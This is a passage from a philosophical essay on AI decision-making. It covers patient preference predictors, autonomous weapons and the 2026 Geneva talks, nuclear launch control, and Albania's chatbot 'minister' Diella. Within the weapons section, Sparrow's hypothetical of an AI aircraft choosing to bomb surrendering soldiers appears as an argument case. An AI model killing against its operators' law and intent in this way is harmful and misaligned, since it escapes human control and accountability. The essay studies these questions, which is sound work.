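A better argument for the daughter is that some decisions belong to a particular person, whether or not she would decide best. Parents would still have the right to name their baby even if software could predict which name the child would like at 30. Similarly, Irene may want her daughter to decide because they have looked after each other for years. If Irene signed a form appointing her daughter, a hospital that overrules the daughter replaces Irene's actual choice with a prediction of what she would have chosen. This argument would hold even if the predictor were always right about treatment.

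This argument does not apply to everyone. Earp and colleagues cite evidence that only 21.8% of patients still gave priority to involving their family after learning that surrogates often don't know what patients want. Most of the others apparently valued their relatives' involvement because they overestimated how accurately relatives could predict their wishes. The argument is also weaker when the law picks the surrogate from a standard list, which could give the decision to an estranged son. A hospital could avoid much of the guesswork by asking people in advance whether they would rather rely on a relative or a predictor, an option that Shalowitz and colleagues raised in 2007.

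Relatives also have interests of their own. HealthDay's *Proxy decision makers may have lasting emotional burden* describes a review of 40 studies covering 2,854 surrogates, many of whom suffered for months or years after deciding. A prediction could relieve a daughter who fears that she alone is choosing her mother's death, but it could also make her feel worse if she went against it. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, a philosopher who works on these predictors, told Stacey Kusterbeck that relatives can go against a patient's wishes by letting her die because of an inheritance or medical bills, or by keeping her alive out of love.

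*Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made decisions for incapacitated patients. Twenty-one supported using predictors, but a common view was that surrogates, rather than the patient's preferences, should determine how the decision is made. The other five would not use one because they had based their decisions on the patient's best interests. A daughter who must live with the outcome deserves to be heard and to have time to say goodbye, but her distress does not seem to entitle her to impose months of treatment that her mother would have refused.

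### Using the prediction as evidence

Doctors could treat the prediction as one piece of evidence and leave the decision with the surrogate. Earp and colleagues favour this arrangement, and would make the predictor optional unless the patient is known to have wanted it. The daughter would keep her authority and could still learn that she may be wrong. But people tend to defer to software, so she should give her own view and her reasons before she sees the prediction. The software should then show her how uncertain the prediction is, along with the original emails, because a language model can generate a convincing but false quotation.

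*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* argues that if a patient's writings contain good evidence of her wishes, her family can use it without a personalised predictor, and if they don't, the predictor has little evidence to use either. This seems too strong, because nobody at a bedside has time to read twenty years of email, and many weak clues may together be informative. But the argument does suggest that finding the relevant passages could be more useful than predicting her choice.

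Evidence can also be biased. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) notes that Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, and attributes this to historical mistrust and cultural differences. A model trained on those orders would learn the pattern but would not distinguish patients who wanted CPR from those who had never trusted a doctor enough to discuss it. Some of the interviewed surrogates also feared that hospitals would use predictors to deny expensive care. A hospital that saves money when a patient refuses treatment should not be the only one to choose and check the software.

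Some patients have nobody to weigh the evidence for them. Six of the fifteen people in the study by Sim and colleagues could not name anyone they trusted to decide on their behalf. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* describes work to extend the agent for people who are ageing alone. The decision about such a patient may fall to a doctor or public guardian who has never spoken with her. Several studies have found that doctors predict patients' wishes even less accurately than relatives do. For these patients, the predictor would not displace anyone with a personal claim to decide. The doctor or guardian would still be responsible for the decision, but should need a good reason to go against a well-tested prediction.

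## Autonomous weapons and the decision to kill

An autonomous weapon finds and attacks targets without a person approving each attack. Navies have used simple ones against incoming missiles for decades, and cheap drones with image recognition now make it practical to use such weapons against people. Many opponents think a machine should never decide to kill, however well it can tell soldiers from civilians. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), called this "a moral red line" in NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) and said that better technology could not fix the problem. Philosophers have spent about twenty years trying to explain exactly what would be wrong with letting a machine make that decision.

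### Identify, select, engage

In September 2026, after more than a decade of talks, government experts in Geneva agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapon systems. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) quotes the definition, which covers systems that combine weapons with other technology and are "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Identifying a target means recognising what it is, such as a tank. Selecting means choosing that tank from everything the weapon could attack, and engaging means attacking it.

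A person can do all of this, some of it, or nothing after launch. The crew of an American Reaper drone watch its video from a distant base, choose the target and fire the missile. The Reaper is therefore remote-controlled, not autonomous.

In other systems, software proposes targets and a person approves them. In 2024, the Israeli magazine +972 reported that a program called Lavender had marked tens of thousands of men in Gaza as suspected militants. Intelligence officers told the magazine that they often spent about 20 seconds on a name, mainly checking that the target was male, although they knew the program was wrong about one time in ten. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described the software as a database for cross-checking intelligence. If the officers' account is right, the people who approved the strikes exercised very little judgment of their own.

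In automatic mode, the Phalanx gun on many warships detects, tracks and shoots at missiles heading for the ship unless the crew stop it. They have only seconds to do so, and they make their main decision earlier, when they switch the gun on.

Soldiers may have no further decisions to make after launching Israel's Harpy drone. It circles over an area for hours, searching for radar signals, and dives into a radar when it finds one. People choose the area and the kind of target but not the particular radar, and no one checks who is near it.

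The Geneva definition depends on this difference between choosing a type of target and choosing a specific target. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the talks, explained the difference on their last day, according to a United Nations transcript. If the people planning an attack have picked a particular enemy formation, they have chosen the target. If they name only a category and the system selects which members to attack, the system counts as autonomous. He added that the test is what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. Aurel Sari, who wrote the EJIL: Talk! article, points out that this could cover a sensor just because it might pass data to a weapon.

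### Who answers for a wrongful death

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow imagines an aircraft run by artificial intelligence that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have clearly shown they want to surrender. The aircraft chooses to attack them and has not malfunctioned. Perhaps it calculates that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this could stand trial for a war crime, and Sparrow asks who should stand trial for the aircraft's attack.

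The programmers may have warned the army that the system could choose badly, and they could not predict everything it would learn to do. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their adult children do. The commander ordered the mission but did not control which targets the aircraft chose. Nobody can punish the machine, because it cannot suffer. This leaves a *responsibility gap*, in which nobody can fairly be blamed. Sparrow thinks a war is just only if somebody can answer for the deaths in it, so he concludes that using these weapons would be wrong.

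The argument that nobody is responsible for what an autonomous weapon does is weakest when applied to the commander. A man who lets an aggressive dog loose in a playground is responsible when it bites a child, even though he didn't control which child it bit. A commander who knows that a weapon sometimes attacks people who are surrendering, and launches it near people who might surrender, has taken a similar risk with their lives. If the weapon is so unpredictable that he has no idea what it will do, launching it at all is reckless. This leaves a responsibility gap only for accidents that a careful commander could not have foreseen.

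Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argue in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016) that we can live with a gap of that size. Engineers build bridges to a standard that allows a very small risk of collapse. If a bridge that met the standard falls down in a freak storm, there may be nobody to blame, but we don't conclude that building bridges is wrong. Simpson and Müller propose that public authorities set a similar standard for weapons. They think what matters morally is whether using the weapons distributes the risks of war fairly, especially the risks to civilians.

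Wars fought by people have the same gap. In October 2015, an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed at least 42 people. The crew had mistaken the hospital for a building the Taliban had seized. The US military disciplined 16 people but charged nobody with a crime, and its investigators said the attack was not a war crime because it was unintentional. Still, the investigators could question the crew and the officers, who had to explain what they had done.

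Sparrow's argument depends more on machines making mistakes than it first appears to. If a machine never killed anyone unlawfully, there would be no crimes to answer for, but a machine only as accurate as the best soldier would still make mistakes, and someone would have to be responsible for them. Under the draft rules in Geneva, responsibility cannot be transferred to machines, a provision that Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) welcomed. That stops an army from blaming the software, but the army also needs to name, before each mission, the officer who will answer for it.

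### Killed by something that cannot know what a life is

In *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012), the philosopher of technology Peter Asaro compares killing in war with court decisions. A legal system that takes people's lives or liberty owes them a process in which a human being considers the evidence and the reasons for acting. Killing in war is also a decision to take a life, so Asaro thinks that a person must make it and that nobody may delegate that authority to a machine.

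Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, based his objection on human dignity. He wrote in a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council that machines "lack morality and mortality" and so should not have the power of life and death over people. He later argued that an autonomous weapon treats its target as a set of data points. A soldier facing another soldier can at least hope that the other man will see him as a human being and hold his fire, but he cannot appeal to a machine.

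This argument would apply even to a perfectly accurate weapon, because the complaint is that nothing involved in the attack could understand what it was destroying. It resembles Susienka's argument about recognition respect in court. Human Rights Watch has also tried to give the objection to autonomous weapons legal force by arguing that fully autonomous weapons would violate "the principles of humanity", which protect people under the Martens Clause in the laws of war where no specific treaty does.

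The obvious reply is that killing someone with a missile doesn't respect their dignity either. The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher makes a version of this argument in *Are Autonomous Weapons Systems a Threat to Human Dignity?* (2016), doubting that these weapons violate dignity any more than other weapons with the same effects. Being torn apart by a shell is no more dignified when a human fired it. Soldiers also kill out of hatred or for fun, which machines cannot do.

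Heyns's defenders can answer that the person who fired the missile made the decision, not the missile, and that person could grasp what a life is. But this is only partly true of most killing in modern war. A gunner who shells a wood because the enemy is believed to be in it does not consider any of the men there individually. He doesn't know how many there are, or whether one of them is trying to surrender. He has decided that whoever is in the wood is a fair target, and a soldier who sends a Harpy to hunt for radars makes much the same decision.

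The two cases differ in how much the person knows when he decides. The gunner has a report about a particular wood on a particular afternoon. Someone who releases a swarm of drones to search a district for armed men over the next three days has chosen only a category of target, and software identifies who fits it. A farmer who carries a rifle to protect his goats may be killed without anyone having thought about him or even his village. If that is what makes the killing wrong, humans can commit the same wrong without autonomous weapons. In "signature strikes", American drone crews attacked people whose names they didn't know because those people's movements fitted a pattern. So the dignity argument is better directed at killing people by category, which autonomous weapons would make much easier, than at machines as such.

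The dignity argument also doesn't cover every autonomous weapon. A Phalanx shooting at a missile has no human target, so it doesn't offend anyone's dignity. This may be why the ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) calls for a ban on weapons that target people rather than on all autonomous weapons. But that distinction is problematic, because a weapon that targets tanks will kill the crews inside them.

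Dignity must also be weighed against survival. If a machine would mistakenly kill half as many civilians as human pilots would, villagers would have good reason to prefer the machine, and it would be strange to tell them that the extra deaths caused by pilots protected their dignity. An enemy soldier has less to gain from the machine's accuracy because he is an intended target either way. The dignity argument may therefore be strongest for combatants, although most public concern is about civilians.

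### Acting for the right reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser focus on the killer rather than the victim in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015). They first argue that nobody can write moral judgment down as a set of rules, so a machine that follows rules will go wrong in situations its programmers did not foresee. This objection is about accuracy, and it has weakened since 2015 because today's AI systems learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules.

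Their second argument assumes the machine always does what a good soldier would. They describe a racist who longs to kill people of a certain ethnic group and joins the army when his country has a just war against them. He obeys every rule and kills only legitimate targets. Most of us would still think it wrong to send him if we could send someone else, apparently because he kills for the wrong reasons. They argue that a machine shares this defect even when its conduct is perfect, because it has no reasons in the relevant sense and so can't act for the right ones.

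However, the racist's defect seems to be hatred. A soldier who kills a legitimate target while thinking about something else is less troubling, though he isn't acting for a noble reason either. Conscripts often fight because they are afraid of their officers or don't want to let their friends down. The laws of war permit a soldier to fire whatever his motive, provided that the target is lawful and he takes proper care.

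There is also a dilemma about what the machine is. If it really decides, perhaps it can have reasons after all. If it is only a complicated tool, the reasons that matter belong to the people who use it, and a commander who launches it to stop an invasion has a good one. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser could fairly reply that his reason is too general, because it doesn't give him a reason to kill a particular truck driver he doesn't know exists. But then the question is again how much the commander knew and decided, and by the same reasoning, the gunner who shells the wood would also be acting wrongly.

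### Ronald Arkin's law-abiding machines

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thinks machines could eventually obey the laws of war better than people do. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), he proposed an "ethical governor", software that checks each attack an autonomous weapon selects before the weapon fires. It compares the attack with the laws of war and the army's rules of engagement, estimates the damage to civilians and nearby buildings, and blocks the attack if it breaks a constraint. If no permitted attack is available, the weapon does not fire.

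Arkin's case rests largely on how badly soldiers behave. He cites a survey of American troops in Iraq that the US Army published in 2006. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of Marines agreed that they should treat all non-combatants with dignity and respect. About one in ten said they had mistreated non-combatants or damaged their property unnecessarily. Fewer than half of the Marines would have reported a comrade for killing an innocent person. A machine does not panic, want revenge for a dead friend, or get so tired that it sees what it expects to see. A frightened 20-year-old at a checkpoint may shoot at a car that doesn't slow down, but a machine has no need to protect itself, so it could wait until it knew whether the driver was an attacker or a civilian with bad brakes.

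That is a serious argument, and it puts the burden of proof on anyone who would ban the weapons permanently. But the governor can be no better than the information it receives. Even with a flawless rule against shooting people who surrender, it might not recognise that a wounded man crawling towards his rifle is trying to move it out of reach. The law also forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage, and there is no agreed scale for weighing the destruction of a bridge against harm to three families. Arkin acknowledged that the technology was not ready and has supported a moratorium until it is.

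A lower error rate may not mean fewer deaths. Suppose 100 strikes by human crews kill ten civilians, and 100 strikes by autonomous weapons kill five. If the autonomous weapons are cheap and put none of an army's own soldiers at risk, the army may carry out 300 strikes where it would have carried out 100, and kill 15 civilians instead of ten.

Soldiers sometimes spare people they could lawfully kill. In the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell had a clear chance to shoot an enemy soldier who was running along a trench half-dressed, holding up his trousers. The man was a lawful target, and a machine that applied the law perfectly could have killed him. Orwell didn't shoot, because he saw a fellow creature and no longer felt like it. Engineers could program machines to spare people who pose no immediate threat, but an army would have little reason to ask for this if the other side didn't do the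 same.

Soldiers can also refuse to take part in unlawful killing. During the My Lai massacre in 1968, the American helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson landed between US troops and Vietnamese villagers and told his crew to fire on the Americans if they attacked the villagers. Arkin's machines are supposed to refuse unlawful orders too, and might do so more reliably than most of the soldiers at My Lai. But whoever controls the software can remove the governor from every machine at once. A dictator who wants to fire on a crowd has always needed willing soldiers, but a government with good enough machines doesn't, so this danger grows as the weapons improve.

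### What meaningful human control requires

The campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. Article 36 (2016) derives the idea from two premises: most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all, and a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer prompts him to, without understanding the situation, does not really have control. By the second premise, officers who spent 20 seconds on each name would not really have control.

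In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined meaningful human control more exactly by setting two conditions. The system must respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it, for example by stopping an attack when the facts that justified it change. Its actions must also be traceable to at least one person who understands both how it works and their own responsibility for its effects. Neither condition requires someone to approve each shot. A Phalanx that fires only at fast objects heading for the ship could meet both, while a drone whose operator trusts a target list he can't check could fail the second.

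Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) argue that the amount of human control should depend on the weapon and the setting. A system that intercepts rockets needs less supervision than one that picks targets of opportunity in a town full of civilians. They criticise a Dutch approach that lets a weapon operate without human restraint once someone has activated it, particularly when it is used around civilians. They also think it is a mistake to require one strict procedure for every weapon.

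This seems the most sensible position. It allows a navy to defend its ships, and it requires a commander who sends a weapon into a town to choose particular targets using recent information. It would also answer much of the dignity argument, provided that the commander has time to look and can call the attack off. Meeting those conditions is a disadvantage against an enemy who doesn't wait. Jamming in Ukraine also cuts the radio link between drones and their pilots, so a drone that can finish its attack alone will hit more targets than one that can't.

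### The Geneva talks

Governments have discussed these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that bans blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. Their expert group formally adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), the session ran into the early hours of the next day after the chair suggested that delegates "stop the clock".

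Much of the argument was about the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which appeared in the expert group's December 2025 draft (CCW GGE, 2025). The United States had objected to treating this as a single standard, arguing that the law of war contains no such requirement and that governments understand the term differently (Reaching Critical Will, *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*). In Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement from the final week, Bonnie Docherty urged delegates to attach the word "human" to both "judgment" and "control". They did not, and delegates describing the agreed text referred to "control and human judgment". Turkey stated for the record that these words create no new legal standard and don't require constant human control.

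Human Rights Watch also reports that Russia, the United States and others insisted on cuts to the final text. The text no longer refers to predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable weapons, to design and development, or to ethical considerations, and it covers only the law of war instead of international law as a whole. It still requires control and human judgment in order to comply with the law. This requirement is weaker than it looks, because if a machine could comply just as well without human judgment, its owner could argue that the requirement had lost its purpose. In effect, the governments agreed on the objection about accuracy and left out the objection in principle.

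A week later, they discussed what to do next at a meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. Austria wanted to start negotiating a protocol that would separate acceptable weapons from unacceptable ones, and South Africa, Switzerland and Panama also wanted negotiations. France was open to negotiations but would accept less. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions, thought the weapons could reduce harm to civilians, and wanted each state to choose its own methods of control. The United States asked for more years of expert discussion. India supported further deliberation and warned against stigmatising the technology. China called for a mandate that everyone could accept, without saying what it should contain.

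The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on binding rules. *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, from the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, includes states that were only open to the idea. The ICRC wanted binding rules within a year. The United States proposed five years of talks about voluntary guidelines, according to NPR, and Russia held up the first day by objecting to the agenda.

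*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the last night. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, so he is not neutral, but his account of the wording is detailed. At about two in the morning, the draft would have had governments "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, the draft said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

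The conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate binding rules. The expert group will work on an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and governments will then decide whether to make it legally binding, Jurist reports. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" while admitting that it could also be seen as falling short, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one outside the convention, as governments did when they banned anti-personnel mines in 1997. The main military powers would probably not sign, but a treaty can still make a weapon harder to defend in public.

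### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A supplier can also withhold a capacity from an army. In early 2026, the AI company Anthropic asked the Pentagon for assurances that it would not use the company's model, Claude, in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused to accept any restrictions beyond those in the law and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep untrustworthy products out of military systems.

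Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February 2026 that the company objected to fully autonomous weapons because current AI models were not reliable enough for them. He said such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, and he offered to help make the models more reliable. Unlike Hinds, he expected the limit he set to change.

The Pentagon's best argument was that the elected government, rather than Anthropic, should decide how the country fights. But a company that refuses to supply something does not gain command of the army, which can buy from someone else or build its own. The argument is stronger if a supplier can change or disable a model that the army already relies on.

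*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, describes how the courts have split. In August, a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November. Both rulings concern how the government may treat a supplier and do not settle whether a machine may decide to kill.

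### Nuclear launch decisions

The United States and China have gone further in writing on nuclear weapons than on other weapons. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. A later president can change that policy. In November 2024, after Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, both governments published accounts saying that the two leaders had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Those accounts are written commitments of a sort, but they are not a treaty and provide no way to check compliance.

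The evidence for a broader promise is weaker. After Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included that commitment. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" but did not mention weapons. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

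The usual argument for these promises is about accuracy, and it cites the night of 26 September 1983, when a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought that a real attack would involve far more than five and reported a false alarm. He was right, since the satellites had apparently detected sunlight reflected off clouds. But a better system would not have raised the alarm, and a different officer might have believed it.

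Some strategists want more automation because faster missiles leave leaders less time to decide. In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019), Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed an AI system that could order retaliation on the president's advance instructions, even if an attack had killed him. An enemy certain of retaliation would have less reason to strike first. But the threat works only if nobody can easily call off the retaliation, which is also why a mistake would be so terrible. Engineers can't measure how often such a system would be wrong in a real nuclear attack because they have none to test it on.

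Even a perfect warning system could show only that missiles were on their way. By then, deterrence would have failed, and a president would have to decide whether to kill millions of people in another country, most of whom had no part in the attack. The president might decide not to. A machine carrying out instructions from the year before could not reconsider them, and the president who gave them would have decided before knowing who had attacked or why.

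## Albania's AI minister and the right to govern

On 11 September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that a chatbot named Diella would be his minister for public procurement (buying roads, medicines and software for the state). The title had no legal force, and fourteen months later the government was only about to start building the system in which Diella would work. Rama argued that a machine would do the job better than corruptible people, but it is unclear whether that would give the machine any right to do it.

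### From chatbot to cabinet

Diella started in January 2025 as an assistant on e-Albania, the website that guides Albanians through public services. Pérez (2026), in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*, reports that the state's information agency, AKSHI, built Diella with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI.

The original promise was that Diella would assess each bid independently, according to Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025). Rama said Diella would be immune to bribes, intimidation and favouritism, and would make tenders "100 percent free from corruption", as Tirana Times (2025) reported. In a later, more cautious description by another law firm, McCarthy Tétrault's *Albania makes history with AI cabinet member legal implications ahead*, Diella would help draft the terms of each tender, set price limits and check bidders'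 documents, and a human expert would review every recommendation before it became official.

Even this smaller role is only planned. A month after the announcement, DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) found that Diella was still giving simple answers on e-Albania, and found no evidence that it decided anything. Besmir Semanaj, an information technology specialist, told DW it was "just a chatbot". The economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, has since set a target of autumn 2027 for bringing AI into procurement, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*. In November 2026, Rama said work on the new system was ready to begin. He also announced a second assistant, "Gjoni", according to 24 Orë's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*.

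The actor Anila Bisha, whose face and voice Diella uses, has taken the government to court. According to DW, she says she agreed to let a chatbot on e-Albania use her likeness for a year, and that nobody told her it would be used for the minister. The government denies misusing her likeness.

### A minister without an office

On 12 September 2025, President Bajram Begaj appointed Rama prime minister by a decree that also gave him "responsibility for the establishment and functioning of the virtual minister". Three days later, Begaj approved a cabinet of 16 that did not include Diella. According to DW, Article 100 of the constitution requires every cabinet member to be a natural person. Sokol Hazizaj, a legal expert, told DW that an algorithm cannot be accountable to citizens as a minister is.

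Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike down parts of both decrees. They argued that the president had created a new ministerial structure and had given the prime minister a responsibility with no basis in the constitution or any law. The Court rejected their request by a majority on 8 October 2026. In its announcement, printed in Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026), it held that using a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace public powers.

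The Court published its full reasons a month later. According to Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026), the Court found that Diella is a program with no legal capacity or rights, so the rules on who may become a minister do not apply to it. The decrees had a legal effect only on Rama, so they were not general rules that the Court could review. The Court also held that the 39 members were not a party to any dispute between branches of the state. Two judges dissented and would have struck the provisions down as unconstitutional.

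The government therefore won because Diella is not legally a minister. A program without legal capacity can't sign a contract, so officials must still sign. Rama is responsible for how the program works. But the ruling does not specify how far officials may rely on Diella's recommendations. If they approve whatever it recommends, as some reviewers of automated benefit decisions do with those systems, Diella will in practice choose the winning bidders without the legal power to do so.

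### The case against corruption

Corrupt officials can steer a tender by writing a specification that only a friend's firm meets, leaking the price limit to that firm, or rejecting a rival's bid over a missing certificate. In the speech published by the Media and Information Agency as *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, Rama promised that Diella would draw each firm's records from more than 40 public registers, so that no business would have to collect papers to bid. That would remove the excuse of the missing certificate. Software could also compare a specification with thousands of others and flag those that seem written for a single firm. Because software has no relatives, it can't be moved by family loyalty or by threats against family members.

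These benefits would be large, because rigged tenders leave ordinary Albanians with overpriced roads and badly equipped hospitals. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) argues that governments need legitimacy as well as ability, but also that a state fails its public if it declines to use a system that would materially improve people's lives.

As evidence of progress, Rama said that direct negotiations without competition fell from 31% of procurement procedures in 2012 to 2.4% last year. In 2025, 23% of Albanian contracts attracted only one bid, compared with 32.3% in the European Union. These figures don't rule out bid rigging, since colluding firms can submit losing bids to make a tender look competitive. Any progress they do show came from ordinary reforms that people made before Diella had any part in procurement.

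Prosecutors are also investigating AKSHI, the agency behind Diella, for tender-rigging. They announced the investigation in December 2025, and the agency's two directors were placed under house arrest, according to Vox News' *How "Diella" was used by Kremlin propaganda to spread disinformation*. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that prosecutors allege officials favoured a criminal group in return for kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes. By mid-August 2026, prosecutors had indicted nobody, and the contract for Diella was not among the suspect tenders. Later that month, Tirana Times' *Arrest Exposes Albania’s Crime-Politics Nexus* (2026) reported the arrest of a businessman wanted by prosecutors.

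Prosecutors suspect that criminals kidnapped a technology entrepreneur and threatened to kill him unless he dropped appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. If the prosecutors are right, even software as incorruptible as promised would not have helped, because it can assess only the bids and complaints that people still dare to submit. Bribes may also shift to whoever maintains the software. A briber who once had to pay a different official for each contract might need to pay only one engineer to skew hundreds of them.

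These problems all concern how well Diella would work, and better design and policing might solve them. The philosophical question is what would follow if they were solved.

### Raz and Estlund on authority

Rama's reasoning resembles a theory that the legal philosopher Joseph Raz set out in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Raz thought that authorities exist to serve the people under them. An authority is legitimate over someone if she would act better on the reasons she already has by following its directives than by deciding for herself. For example, a climber crossing a glacier already has reason to avoid the crevasses, and her guide knows where they are. If she obeyed him only when she already agreed, she would gain nothing from his knowledge. Raz concluded that a legitimate directive replaces her own weighing of the reasons it covers, rather than giving her one more reason to weigh.

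This kind of authority can cover some people and matters but not others. Raz gives the example of an expert pharmacologist, who may not be subject to the government's authority on drug safety even though most people are. Similarly, Diella could have authority over officials who evaluate tenders but not over teachers.

Raz also spelled out an exception in *The Problem of Authority* (2006). His test does not confer authority where deciding for oneself matters more than deciding correctly. Software might pick a better husband for a woman than she would, but she would have no duty to marry him.

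David Estlund challenges any theory that derives authority from good results by asking the expert, "what makes you boss?" In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he argues that nobody may rule others on a justification that some reasonable people could reject. Rule by experts fails this condition because reasonable people disagree about who the experts are. Estlund also values competence, and part of his case for democracy is that it tends to decide better than chance. But he thinks a citizen who loses a vote can accept majority rule as a fair way to settle the matter, while she need not accept that someone else knows best.

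Raz's test therefore depends on whether following the authority would actually help people do what they have reason to do, and Estlund's on whether they could all reasonably accept that it would.

### A tender for a bridge

Suppose a town needs a bridge, and the law awards the contract to the cheapest bid that meets a published safety standard. The lowest bid, €3.9 million, relies on steel that fails the standard. The next lowest, €4.2 million, meets it. A third firm bids €4.8 million and employs the brother of a member of the evaluation committee. Software ranks the €4.2 million bid first. In 200 earlier tenders, it identified the right winner 195 times, while committees did so 150 times.

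On Raz's test, the software seems to have authority over the committee. Its members already have a duty to choose the cheapest safe bid, and they would do so more often if they followed the software's ranking. The exception doesn't apply to them, because officials have no personal stake worth protecting in choosing the town's builder themselves.

Estlund would ask who put the software in charge. If an elected parliament had passed a law requiring committees to adopt the ranking, he could accept the arrangement, because the parliament would have settled what counts as the best bid. A losing firm could reasonably accept a published rule and a tested way of applying it. Without such a law, the software's record would be a good reason to consult it but would not give it the right to decide.

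The two theories give different answers if students in Tirana build an even more accurate program and post its rankings online. Raz's test appears to give the students' program authority over the committee, which is hard to believe. Raz could reply that officials also have reason to keep to a procedure that bidders know in advance, because switching to whichever program was best that month would be unfair to bidders. He could also point to his view that political authority requires the effective power to get people to comply. These replies are convincing, but they make the ranking's authority depend on how it came to be used as well as on its accuracy.

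In September 2025, Rama showed parliament a video in which Diella's avatar said, "Judge me not by my origin, but by my function." That is good advice for a bridge inspection, but when a decision binds other people, its origin matters too. A forged letter awarding a building contract is invalid even if the forger has picked the right firm.

### A tax rate

Suppose the government needs another €300 million a year. It could add two percentage points to everyone's income tax, or eight points to the tax on the richest tenth. Software predicts, correctly, that either plan would raise the money and that the second would drive some high earners abroad. Parliament would be foolish to ignore the prediction, but it would still have to decide how much the rich owe everyone else.

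Suppose that question also has a right answer, and that the software is better than any person at finding it. Each citizen has reason to pay a fair share, and on Raz's test she would do so more reliably by following the software. His exception does not obviously apply, because it protects decisions that belong to one person, such as whom to marry, and no citizen has the right to set the tax rate by herself. Raz also valued democracy mainly for its results, so if the software's results were better, his theory could let it set the tax.

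Estlund would answer no, even if the software were right. A shopkeeper can reasonably think the chosen plan unjust, and telling her that the program understands justice better than she does only repeats the claim she disputes. After a parliamentary vote, she can at least be told that her ballot counted as much as anyone's and that her side may win next time.

Raz's theory would come closer to this answer if his exception also covered decisions that people have reason to make together. Extending it to taxation seems justified, because citizens work out what they owe one another when they set taxes, and they wouldn't be doing that if they were just given the answer. But the extension must have a limit, because deciding together would begin to matter less than deciding well if a parliament's budgets kept leaving hospitals unable to treat patients.

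Estlund faces his own difficulty in saying who counts as reasonable. A builder who rejects the software because he can no longer bribe anyone should not have a veto, but if the standard excluded everyone who doubts the software, the condition would always be met. The line is easier to draw for the bridge, where the law has fixed the goal, than for the tax, where people disagree about the goal itself.

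### Government that citizens cannot follow

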